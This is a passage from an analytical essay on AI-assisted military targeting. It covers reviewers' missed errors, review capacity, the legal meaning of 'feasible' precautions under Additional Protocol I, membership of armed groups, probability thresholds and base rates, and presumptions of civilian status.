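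Checking faces against identity photographs is closer to target review, because most pairs match and the checker has to notice the exception. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half of all cases, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever answer was less common, even with a milder split of 80 to 20.

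Experiments have had mixed results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two face-matching studies that found no significant difference in performance. It also notes that it is unclear how rare mismatches affect people who, like target reviewers, have an AI aid.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent missed errors. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake identity cards. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs and were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but neither their training nor their length of service explained why. These results are a reason to be cautious about the cadets' advantage,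 which comes from one test at one academy.

People could miss rare items for several reasons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished sensitivity, which is how well people can tell images that contain an item from images that don't, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report finding something. Making items rarer had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand much more evidence. A reviewer who has approved fifty correct files might notice something odd in the next one and decide that it is probably nothing.

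In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed targets to participants' minds drifting from the task.

The laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for target reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and target reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people put more borderline cases into a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who behaved that way would become more suspicious as errors became less common. Small studies with large effects also appeared more likely to be published. Most of the experiments used items that appeared in only 2% to 5% of images.

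### What review capacity allows

Suppose software makes N proposals with a wrong share of p, and reviewers have a detection rate of d. If every refusal holds, then:

wrong approvals = N × p × (1 − d)

The following examples use invented figures for the share of proposals that are wrong and the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Ten reviewers on ten-hour shifts have 100 hours between them. They can spend half an hour on each proposal if they receive 200, but only six minutes if they receive 1,000.

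| Workload for ten reviewers | Time per proposal | Wrong proposals (p = 10%) | Assumed detection rate | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals in one day | 6 minutes | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 200 proposals in one day | 30 minutes | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 proposals over five days | 30 minutes | 100 | 80% | 20 |

Most of the drop from 70 wrong approvals to 4 comes from considering fewer targets, so it overstates the benefit of careful review. With 200 proposals, reviewers who caught only 30% of the errors would still approve just 14 wrong targets. A fairer comparison uses the same 1,000 proposals at both speeds. Reviewing them over five days instead of one reduces the wrong approvals from 70 to 20.

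That reduction comes entirely from the higher detection rate. If the rate stayed at 30%, the reviewers would approve 70 wrong targets no matter how many days they took.

At 20 seconds per file, the disputed pace reported from Gaza, one person could review 1,000 files in about five and a half hours. At half an hour per file, the same list would take 500 hours, a day's work for 50 reviewers or a week's work for ten. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

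An army could find the 500 hours needed to review 1,000 targets before a planned opening assault such as the one on Iran. Keeping up is much harder when software proposes another 1,000 every day. Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each file can clear 200 a day, so the backlog grows by 800. The waiting files also become less reliable as people move and buildings change use. The commander must then find more reviewers, discard proposals or shorten the reviews.

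### Does more time help?

For simplicity, the example assumes that 10% of proposals are wrong at both workloads, although a commander who could examine only 200 would probably choose the best-supported ones. It also assumes that reviewers never refuse a lawful target and do not get tired.

The most important assumption is that giving reviewers half an hour instead of six minutes raises the share of errors they catch from 30% to 80%. None of the experiments described here tested this for target files.

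Research on searching for rare items gives some reason to doubt that more time would help reviewers catch errors. People tend to miss items more often when those items are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect in earlier work, and that showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with short, longer and no time limits.

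In those experiments, however, participants with more time could only keep looking at the same picture. A target reviewer can use the extra time to get evidence missing from the file, which makes a higher detection rate more likely.

### If the software improves

Supporters of targeting software can reasonably reply to these calculations that better software would send reviewers fewer wrong proposals. If the share of wrong proposals fell from 10% to 2%, 1,000 proposals would include 20 wrong ones instead of 100. Even if the reviewers caught none of those, they would wrongly approve 20, far fewer than the 70 in the first example.

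If the improved software's wrong share is below the old value of p × (1 − d), which is 7% in this case, it will lead to fewer wrong approvals for the same number of proposals, even if reviewers stop checking altogether.

A small improvement in the software's accuracy might not reduce the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve. Suppose the wrong share of 1,000 targets falls from 10% to 8%, and reviewers who now meet fewer errors catch only 10% of them instead of 30%. They would approve 72 wrong targets, up from 70. Some evidence suggests that good software makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If developers have removed the obvious mistakes, the civilians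 still on the list may be those whose data look most like a fighter's.

An army might also use better software to attack more targets. If it raised proposals to 5,000 a day, the same ten reviewers would have 72 seconds for each. If 2% of the proposals were wrong, there would again be 100 wrong proposals, and reviewers who caught 10% of them would let 90 through. There would be more mistaken strikes than in the first example, though they would make up a smaller share of all strikes.

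Human checks of a target's status also stop fewer errors as the software improves. If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and reviewers caught 10% of those, they would spend 100 hours to stop two wrong targets. Reviewers might protect more civilians by spending some of that time finding out who else was in each building. Software that is better at recognising fighters does not reduce the risk that attacks on genuine fighters will cause excessive civilian harm. The formula leaves out such attacks because it counts only unlawful targets.

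### More reviewers or a second system

An army can use extra reviewers to share out the files or have two people read each one. With 50 reviewers instead of ten, it could spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 proposals in a single day, and on the invented figures 20 wrong targets would get through instead of 70. This works only if the new reviewers are as good as the old ones. White and colleagues found large differences among passport officers, which suggests selecting reviewers by testing them on files with known answers, since years of service may be a poor guide.

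If two people read each file and either can refuse it, the number of wrong approvals becomes N × p × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂), provided their mistakes are independent. Two such reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would let through 49 of every 100 wrong targets. If they look at the same evidence and miss the same errors, they would let through 70, as many as one reviewer alone.

Double reading without extra staff could make detection worse, because each reader would have three minutes per file instead of six. If each reader then caught only 15% of wrong targets, about 72 would get through. Becker and colleagues describe mixed results from experiments with two searchers. One study found that a second person reduced the rare-item effect, and another found that it did not. A second reader is more likely to help if they have different evidence and do not know what the first decided.

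A second program also needs to make different mistakes from the first. A program that compared each address with a recent image might have caught the error at Minab, while one that relied on the same outdated database would have repeated it.

Suppose a second program flags 60 of the 100 wrong proposals, along with 45 of the 900 lawful ones. More than half of the flagged proposals are wrong, versus a tenth of all proposals. If reviewers spend half an hour on each flagged proposal and catch 80% of the errors, 12 wrong targets get through. That leaves about three minutes for each of the other proposals. If reviewers catch 15% of the 40 errors there, another 34 get through. The total is 46, compared with 70 without the second program.

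Most of the remaining mistakes are in the files the program did not flag. Reviewers might assume those files are safe and so catch an even smaller share of the mistakes. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The reported over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike would be an error of this kind.

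An army could also plant files with known errors among the real ones. Becker and colleagues tried a version of this with 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary images. Participants detected more of these Ts when the researchers added images known to contain a T and told participants afterwards whether they had found it. Inserting a short block in which half the images contained a T also helped. False alarms remained rare with both methods. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which short bursts where the item appeared often also improved detection but increased false alarms.

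Many countries already require a similar system at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker and colleagues found that this mainly helped screeners spot items resembling the planted ones. Planting files with outdated images might therefore do little to help reviewers notice when software has mistaken a civilian for a fighter.

Commanders could also plant files with known errors to estimate how often their own reviewers catch errors, at least of the kinds planted. They would need a reliable way to remove those files before anyone could act on them.

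## Whether armies must slow down to review properly

Article 57 requires attackers to check targets only as far as is "feasible." The meaning of that word therefore determines whether a commander may shorten reviews when software proposes targets faster than his staff can check them.

### What "feasible" means

Wolf traces the discussion of the term "feasible" from the ICRC's draft rules of the 1950s to the records of the conference that adopted Additional Protocol I. Delegates chose it over a stricter duty to "ensure" that targets were military. The Protocol does not define "feasible", and the usual definition, "practicable or practically possible", comes from the 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the 1996 protocol also requires attackers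 to take into account "all circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations".

Most rules of humanitarian law apply no matter how burdensome they are to follow. Wolf gives the example of the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which binds a state even if compliance would be expensive. The duty to verify targets is different because it requires only what is "feasible", which allows an attacker to consider whether checking would slow the operation, use up staff, expose troops to danger or let the target get away. Without some such limit, the duty would have no end, since another day of surveillance would nearly always add a little confidence.

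Wolf turns the definition into a test. An attacker must take a precaution if its humanitarian benefit, chiefly the number of civilians it would spare, outweighs its military cost. (His sentence refers to the cost of "not taking" the measure, but his examples show that he means the cost of taking it.)

Under this test, the duty depends on how often the software errs. An extra check might halve the number of wrong targets but delay the strikes. On a list of 1,000 proposed targets, it would remove 100 wrong ones if the error rate were 20%, but only five if it were 1%. The delay is the same, so an army might have to accept it when using the worse system but not the better one. An army that has never measured its error rate cannot apply the test, and Wolf counts measuring it as a precaution in its own right.

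The text supports this balance only in part. It is hard to take humanitarian and military considerations into account without comparing them. But "practicable" normally describes what someone is able to do, and the drafters wrote an explicit comparison when they wanted one. The proportionality rule prohibits harm that is "excessive in relation to" the advantage, while the verification rule contains no such phrase. A stricter reader could conclude that an attacker who can carry out a check must do so, even for a small benefit, unless the military disadvantage is serious enough to make the check impractical. Wolf does not claim that benefits and disadvantages have to be proportionate, only that someone must decide which prevails, so his test does not specify how much delay protecting a civilian's life would justify.

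Wolf adds that even without the precaution, an attack must meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. A commander bound by the Protocol may not bomb a family home while he doubts that it has a military use, however burdensome the check.

### Two hundred checked and eight hundred waiting

Take again the army that can properly verify 200 targets a day while its software proposes 1,000. Must it leave the other 800 alone?

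Those who think armies must slow down can point out that targeting law never obliges anyone to attack, so a commander can let a proposal wait without breaking its rules. Attacking without doing everything feasible to verify the target, however, breaches Article 57. The army also created the shortage of time itself, by choosing software that produces proposals at this rate and not hiring enough people to examine them.

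Armed forces openly seek to make targeting faster. Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a prototype that the British army tested in Estonia in 2025 and presented as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* relays a Washington Post finding that the Israeli military used up a list of targets in Gaza compiled over years, then used AI to generate new ones so it could keep up its pace of strikes. If that is right, the military set the pace first and then looked for targets to sustain it. The Israeli military maintains that its targeting decisions comply with the law.

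In a June 2026 briefing for United Nations talks on military AI, Human Rights Watch accepted that the feasibility of precautions depends on context but called it "not infinitely elastic". It argued that a party cannot legally excuse missed precautions by citing a lack of time for verification if it chose the AI-enabled method that shortened that time.

The briefing cites the article by Dorsey and Bo for this rule, but no treaty provision or judgment that establishes it. The treaty definition covers "all circumstances ruling at the time" and does not exclude circumstances that the attacker created.

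But the argument can succeed without a special rule against self-made excuses. Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and planners can usually schedule fewer or later strikes. Wolf, too, treats the choice between a slower human method and a faster one with software as a stage at which attackers must take precautions. A reviewer with six minutes for a file may be doing everything he can, but the planner might have been able to give him thirty.

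The disagreement is then about whether waiting is a feasible precaution. Wolf counts delay as a military disadvantage, so his test neither automatically requires waiting nor rules it out. A commander whose reviewers ran out of time has to explain what military disadvantage would have followed from giving them more, because the lack of time is not a defense by itself.

### What waiting costs

Defenders of a fast tempo answer that slowing down would often have done great harm. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that American forces once passed up a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, because of restrictive rules of engagement. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Planners also told him that getting a target in Syria approved in 2015 could take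 more than 45 days.

Nobody can answer Deptula's question, but it is a fair one, since some targets that escape go on to kill. His examples are weaker as evidence against verification. In the early months of the war in Afghanistan, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and Deptula blames the delays in Syria on a demand for complete certainty that strikes on some targets would harm no civilians. Humanitarian law requires neither, and a government could drop both without spending less time establishing what a target is.

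Defenders can also point out that the law has never set a maximum number of strikes per day. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Still, the duty to check every target limits how many an army can lawfully strike in a day. That limit rises when the army adds reviewers or finds a quicker way to make the same check, but not just because the software has become faster.

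The argument that armies should slow down to review targets is hardest to defend in a war between major powers. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, compared with a handful of sorties a day in counter-terrorism. If an enemy is landing troops, a defender who leaves four-fifths of the targets until the next day may lose the war before then.

Yet most of the targets Deptula describes are easy to verify. He mentions an invasion force crossing the Taiwan Strait and a missile commander in a buried headquarters, where he thinks civilian harm would not be an issue. An army that can check only 200 family homes a day could probably check several thousand warships and landing craft, so a high volume of such targets need not make its review less thorough. Deptula's other example, the enemy's lines of communication, is harder to verify because civilians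 use roads and railways too.

In *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?*, Muhammedally (2021) also disputes that a war between major powers would be fought away from civilians, and expects it to reach dense cities. She works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which trains armed forces to reduce civilian harm. An American defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that exploiting speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could make weapons aimed at military targets hit civilians instead. Better target files would not remove the danger from jamming.

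### Law or policy?

Some American military lawyers believe that two decades of counter-insurgency taught their forces to check more than the law requires. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's most senior lawyer, made this case in a speech published as Duke University's *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT "hangover"* (2020). The "hangover" is the habits that commanders formed under the tight rules of engagement of counter-insurgency (COIN) and counter-terrorism (CT). In 2021 he and Colonel Peter Hayden developed the argument in "The Eighteenth Gap", published in Military Review. The title refers to gaps in the Army's ability to fight a conventional war, to which they added a legal one. EJIL: Talk!'s *Closing the Gaps* describes the legal gap as the distance between what the law of war requires and what some people believe it requires. Articles of War's *Multi-Domain Operations* attributes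 the gap at first to experience and policy spilling over from earlier wars.

Pede restated his position in Articles of War's *Mind the Gap* (2024), after the Pentagon issued a new instruction on reducing civilian harm. He supported the instruction but insisted that it was policy and created no new law. He recalled a 2020 exercise in which six infantry commanders came under mortar and artillery fire from a fortified city and did not shoot back. They believed they had the authority to return fire but checked with headquarters first. Pede argued that such hesitation could get soldiers killed in a large war.

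World Politics Review's *Get the U.S. Military Out of the Counterterrorism and Nation-Building Business* soon accused Pede and Hayden of writing derisively about a long shift toward protecting civilians. Muhammedally, replying to arguments of this kind, accepted that some of the rules were policy, but explained why commanders had adopted them. In Afghanistan and Iraq, soldiers kept killing civilians they mistook for fighters, including people at checkpoints and people digging irrigation ditches. Commanders therefore told soldiers to look for signs of hostile intent before shooting. In her view, this helped soldiers comply with the principle of distinction where fighters were hard to recognise, without changing the law. She did not propose the same instruction for a column of enemy armour. She also cited research by Chris Kolenda, a former US Army colonel, and his co-authors, who had high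 confidence that NATO's reforms to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan neither impeded its strategic aims nor made its troops less safe.

Pede and Muhammedally disagree more about supervision and tempo than about verification. Pede writes that the first rule on the battlefield is to kill only lawful targets, and that soldiers may shoot members of a declared hostile force on sight "once positively identified". He complains about officers who still ask permission after identifying the enemy.

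The debate affects how to interpret the army's figure of 200 verified targets. If the figure is low because each file waits for a general's signature or must meet a zero-casualty rule, the commander can drop those requirements and lawfully clear more files. If 200 is all the staff can verify while doing only what Article 57 requires, Pede's argument does not help the commander clear more.

*Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) draws on planning documents and conversations with serving and former military lawyers who are preparing for war with an adversary such as China. Modirzadeh considers their work a far-reaching attempt to reshape how Americans interpret existing law, with more weight on speed and commanders' discretion and less on outside scrutiny, though the lawyers usually describe it as a modest clarification. Her argument matters for what counts as "feasible" because what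 is practicable depends on preparation. An army that trains and staffs itself to fight without detailed checks will find them impracticable when war comes.

Senior commanders disagree about how much room there will be for legal advice. General Murray of the US Army recalled in a speech that the command's lawyer always had a say when staff gathered around the map (Breaking Defense, 2021). He expected such discussions to become "few and far between" and did not propose a substitute. Votel (2026), a retired general, told military lawyers that independent legal advice is part of combat effectiveness, including in fast operations.

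### Imposed and chosen urgency

An enemy attack can limit the time available for review. In *Mind the Gap*, Pede imagines American troops under assault from the edge of a town. To survive, they must fire into buildings the enemy is using, and they may not know whether civilians are still inside. He accepts that the proportionality rule applies, but expects the assessment to be brief and lacking in detail. On any sensible reading of "feasible", the law may require only a few seconds' thought.

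Even when troops are under fire, there is sometimes more than a few seconds to decide whether to strike. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the buildings would have been lawful. But the bombs would also have destroyed surrounding structures, and the fire did not appear to be killing anyone. He and his wingman held back, and 15 minutes later a gunship better suited to the task arrived and destroyed the firing positions.

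An attacker working from a stored list of homes sets its own deadline. Nobody is shooting from the houses, and the addresses will be the same next week. Waiting therefore brings little military disadvantage, so even Wolf's test, which gives full weight to such disadvantages, would normally require a proper check. The school at Minab was on a list of this kind.

Fleeting targets fall between these cases. A rocket launcher that will be gone in an hour gives the attacker a real reason to hurry. A man who comes home for one night also offers only a short opportunity, but most of the verification doesn't have to happen that night. When his phone triggers an alert, staff must quickly check whether he is there and who is with him. They could have established weeks earlier whether he belongs to an armed group, so the alert doesn't justify rushing that decision.

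An attacker's first strikes can also turn stored targets into fleeting ones. Once the first bombs fall, commanders leave their offices and crews disperse their launchers, so an army that spreads 1,000 strikes over five days will miss many of the later targets. Losing surprise is a real military disadvantage, but an army can often keep surprise by postponing the whole opening attack until its staff have checked the list, unless the enemy is about to strike first or the intelligence will go stale. Surprise is also a poor reason to rush strikes on buildings, because they cannot move.

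Whether the army must leave its 800 unchecked targets alone therefore depends on what they are. It should not attack homes and other fixed sites until someone has checked them, unless it can point to serious consequences of waiting. It may attack a launcher or an advancing unit after a shorter check if taking longer would be too damaging, provided that the short check resolves any real doubt about the target and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

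The distinction does not settle how much advantage a government may insist on. A government that wants to win in a week rather than a month will count every day of checking as a military disadvantage. Neither the treaty definition nor Wolf's test sets how much weight that preference deserves. Human Rights Watch would give it none if the haste is self-imposed. That rule is clearer, but it goes further than the treaty text. Muhammedally partly answers the question by arguing that the danger to civilians grows with the war, so humanitarian considerations increase along with military ones.

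### Stopping an attack

An attacker's duties continue after he has approved a target. As Muhammedally sets out, he must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol does not limit this duty to those who planned the attack, so the crew must follow it too. The ICRC's study of customary law words the duty a little more softly, as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The difference matters once a missile has been launched and cannot be recalled.

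The duty to cancel an attack depends on what "becomes apparent", and less is likely to become apparent in a fast campaign. Staff who have moved on to the next file may never learn that the situation at the last target has changed, and a crew that has only coordinates cannot recognise a mistake. The obligation to keep watching has to come from the continuing duty of verification, because the wording on cancellation doesn't impose it by itself.

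For the same reason, a commander may not launch strikes on 800 unchecked targets and rely on someone to cancel the mistaken ones. Cancellation is meant for facts that emerge late, and it does not make up for skipping checks the commander could have made before giving the order.

A lawyer's last-minute objection can take very little time. In his essay for Articles of War, Pede recalls an ambush in Mogadishu in 1993, when he was a captain and Army lawyer. The brigade commander heard a shout of "Grenade!" over the radio and ordered helicopters to fire on a crowd of fighters and civilians. Pede had said only "But, Sir" when the commander changed the order to warning shots into a wall. The crowd scattered, and there were no American or civilian casualties. Pede could object in time because he was in the operations room and the staff had not yet passed on the order.

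## Approving targets by category and probability score

An army that cannot examine every file in time can still decide some questions once for many targets. Armies already do this when they declare a force hostile. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), certain officials may designate an armed force or group as hostile in the rules of engagement. American troops may then attack its members without waiting for them to commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. According to a rules-of-engagement card for the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003, the correct response to an unarmed enemy soldier who notices an American and only stares was to shoot him.

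The manual bases this permission on membership. A member shares the group's hostile intent, and his commanders could give him a combat role at any time, so he is a lawful target even while he eats or sleeps. The main exceptions are people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, along with medical staff and chaplains.

Wolf calls such a decision collective legal qualification. One declaration can cover 30,000 people, but it settles only whom the law allows troops to attack. It does not establish whether a man asleep in a particular house belongs to the group, so troops must still positively identify him as a member before they fire. A mistake in the declaration also does more damage than a mistake about one man. If officials wrongly included clerks in ministries that the group runs, troops would kill civilians even if they identified everyone correctly.

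### Who belongs to an armed group

Membership of a state's army is usually clear, but lawyers disagree about who belongs to an armed group. The ICRC counts only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning those whose lasting role is to fight. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) explains that this generally excludes people who do supply and support work for the group, even though soldiers who do the same work for a state are lawful targets at any time. The ICRC treats the group's support workers as civilians, who lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

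The American definition is broader. Under the manual, anyone who is formally or functionally part of the group is a member, and one sign of functional membership is doing tasks like those of a state army's combat or support troops. Sympathy with the group's goals is not enough. A man who drives food to the group's fighters every week may well be a member under this definition, and if so, troops could attack him even while he is asleep in bed. The ICRC would consider him a civilian, and he probably would not lose his protection even while delivering the food.

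Supporters of the American view think it unfair that an insurgent group's cook should have more protection than an army's cook. Supporters of the ICRC's view can answer that an army's cook has enlisted and wears a uniform, while an armed group's helpers are hard to tell apart from the civilians around them, so a broad definition of membership exposes many people who never joined the group to attack.

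The manual lists direct signs of membership, such as a rank, an oath, a uniform or a name on a membership list. Because members often hide their ties, it also lists indirect signs, such as entering a safehouse closed to outsiders, using the group's clandestine routes or travelling with its members in remote places. For several of these it cites American court rulings on detainees, including one that called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence. A detainee can contest that inference before a judge, but a man in a target file cannot, because he does not know that anyone has made it.

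Former members have a similar problem. Under the manual, a man may no longer be attacked once he has clearly cut his ties with the group, but he is responsible for showing this to the opposing forces. Software trained on old records could keep flagging a man who left years ago and doesn't know he needs to prove it.

Developers of targeting software must take a side in the dispute, whether or not they realise it. If their examples of "members" include drivers and bookkeepers, the software will learn to flag people in those jobs. An army that accepts the ICRC's definition would have to count many of those flags as errors.

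### Uniforms, phones and scores

Wolf distinguishes two kinds of evidence for deciding whether someone belongs to a category of lawful targets. Occasionally an observer can see the fact that makes a person a target, which Wolf calls a legally determinative feature. For example, the army may have approved attacks on people who carry munitions for a group, and a camera shows a man carrying them.

More often the observer relies on a proxy, a feature that has no legal importance itself but tends to accompany the fact that does. A uniform, for example, is only evidence that a soldier belongs to the enemy's armed forces, which is what makes him a lawful target. It is excellent evidence in a war between states that make their soldiers, and only their soldiers, wear uniforms. For armed groups that hide among civilians, there is no equally good evidence of membership. Frequent changes of phone are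 a much weaker proxy because many civilians change phones too.

Software can combine weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's example, a person with just one of ten weak features is only slightly more likely to be a fighter than someone without it, but a person with all ten has a 90% probability of being one. With nine features, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. Other features can lower the probability. If the group has no female fighters, being a woman could reduce it to 0.1%, regardless of the other features. Real systems would use more features and combine them in more complicated ways.

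Wolf reads Lavender's reported ratings from 1 to 100 as probabilities of this kind. But a score of 90 is a 90% probability only if about nine in ten of the people who receive it are fighters. A program might rank people in roughly the right order without meeting that condition. It might also meet the condition at first and stop after a bombardment has made thousands of civilians change their phones and addresses. Fewer than nine in ten of the people scored 90 would then be fighters, though the scores would look the same.

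Finding the person later also depends on probabilities. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that facial recognition returns a confidence score, never a definite yes or no. The system converts a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces, and someone must choose what score counts as a match. If a man on the list is 95% likely to be a fighter and the man on camera is 95% likely to be the man on the list, the chance that both are true is about 90%, assuming the two errors are unrelated.

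### Choosing the threshold

An army that uses probability scores must set a threshold for approving targets. In Wolf's illustration, 99% of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. A commander who requires every feature will therefore miss half the fighters. If he accepts people who show 90% of the features, he will find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Andersin describes the same trade-off for facial recognition.

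Wolf does not give results for the looser threshold, so the following figures are invented for a group with 1,000 fighters. The strict threshold flags 500 fighters and five civilians, so 99% of the flags are correct. The looser one flags 800 fighters and 200 civilians, so 80% are correct. A commander who loosens the threshold therefore adds 300 fighters and 195 civilians to the list. Civilians make up 39% of the added names but 20% of the whole list, so the overall error rate understates how often the added names are wrong.

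Wolf treats a stricter threshold as a possible precaution, subject to the same feasibility test as any other. With these hypothetical figures, the commander would have to explain why finding 300 more fighters justified putting 195 more civilians on the list.

### How a 1% error rate can make nearly half the flags wrong

Even software that rarely flags a civilian can produce a list with a large share of civilians if few of the people it scans are fighters. In another invented example, an army scans 2.3 million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians.

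| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 22,700 | 2,247,300 | 2,270,000 |
| Everyone | 49,700 | 2,250,300 | 2,300,000 |

The false positive rate, the fraction of all civilians whom the software wrongly flags, is 1%. The wrong share, the fraction of flagged people who are civilians, is 22,700 out of 49,700, or about 46%. The two figures differ so much because there are about 76 civilians for every fighter, and 1% of a very large group is still a large number of people. In general, if b is the share of fighters in the population, t the fraction of fighters flagged and f the false positive rate, then:

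wrong share = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + tb]

People often confuse the two measures, partly because the terminology is inconsistent. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for the share of flagged people who are civilians, while statisticians normally use it for the share of civilians who are flagged. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The software in this example classifies 98.9% of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98.7% correctly.

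To reduce the share of civilians among the people it flags to 10% while still finding 27,000 fighters, the software would have to flag no more than 3,000 civilians, a false positive rate of about 0.13%. To reduce that share to 1%, it would have to flag no more than about 270 civilians, or roughly one in 8,300.

Searching a smaller population also helps. If other intelligence had already narrowed the search to 60,000 people, half of them fighters, the same software would flag 27,000 fighters and 300 civilians, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the civilians left after such a selection would probably resemble fighters more closely than most people do. Still, an army cannot assume that an error rate from one place or stage of a campaign will hold in the next.

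The disagreement over membership also changes the result. If 10,000 of the 22,700 flagged civilians did support work for the group, a lawyer who applied the broad American definition might count them as members and conclude that about 26% of the people on the list were wrongly flagged. A colleague who followed the ICRC would still put that share at 46%, even if the two agreed about what every person on the list had done.

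### The rules on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". If there is doubt about whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is serving military action, Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume that it is not.

The difference between "considered" and "presumed" was deliberate. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, describe the drafting in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The delegates removed "presumed" from the rule on persons partly to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, and partly because several delegations wanted wording that soldiers would readily understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule was meant to stop soldiers from shooting people before checking whether they were lawful targets, without imposing a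 courtroom's burdens of proof. They also point out that the rule on objects covers only those ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes, which excludes means of transport and communications facilities. If software proposes a railway bridge as a target, the attacker must still verify it, but does not start from a presumption that it is civilian.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is too much. Read literally, they protect the person if there is any doubt. But some doubt nearly always remains in war, so this would prohibit most attacks on anyone out of uniform. States have therefore adopted looser readings. Britain applies the rule only where there is "substantial doubt". Under its manual, Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A manual on air and missile warfare, drawn up by experts at Harvard, permits an attack on a normally civilian object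 if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become a military objective.

In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects software to force states to be more exact about how much certainty they require, because a program needs a numerical threshold. A state might decide, for instance, that 80% certainty amounts to an absence of doubt. He accepts that the threshold could vary with the situation, but argues that it must never be below 50%, since an attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

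Vestner's minimum looks far too low when applied to the list of 49,700 people. About 54% of them are fighters, so the average flag would meet the minimum, yet attacking everyone flagged would kill almost as many civilians as fighters. His illustrative 80% would exclude the list but would still allow one in every five people targeted to be a civilian. A commander would at least have to defend a written number, whereas a soldier's "reasonable grounds" may hide a standard just as low.

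A standard of certainty that varies with the circumstances can let military advantage influence whether a man is judged a civilian. This seems wrong, because his status does not depend on how useful it would be to kill him. Defenders of a flexible standard can reply that it concerns how to act when nobody knows his status. A sentry who sees a possible suicide bomber running at a crowded gate cannot wait for the certainty he would want before shooting a man in a field. This reply offers little support to an army with a stored list of homes, because a flexible standard should demand more certainty than usual when the target is asleep and the attacker can wait.

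### The American manual's change of 2023

The United States used to reject any presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual asserted that customary law contained no such presumption, and warned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* accused the department of fundamental legal errors, including citing its sources improperly.

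The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023 and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, 2024). The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

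Under the revised manual, commanders who act in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. But commanders may not speculate. One of the manual's examples, which bears on the reported checks in Gaza, is that being a male of military age, with no further information, is not enough to make someone a target.

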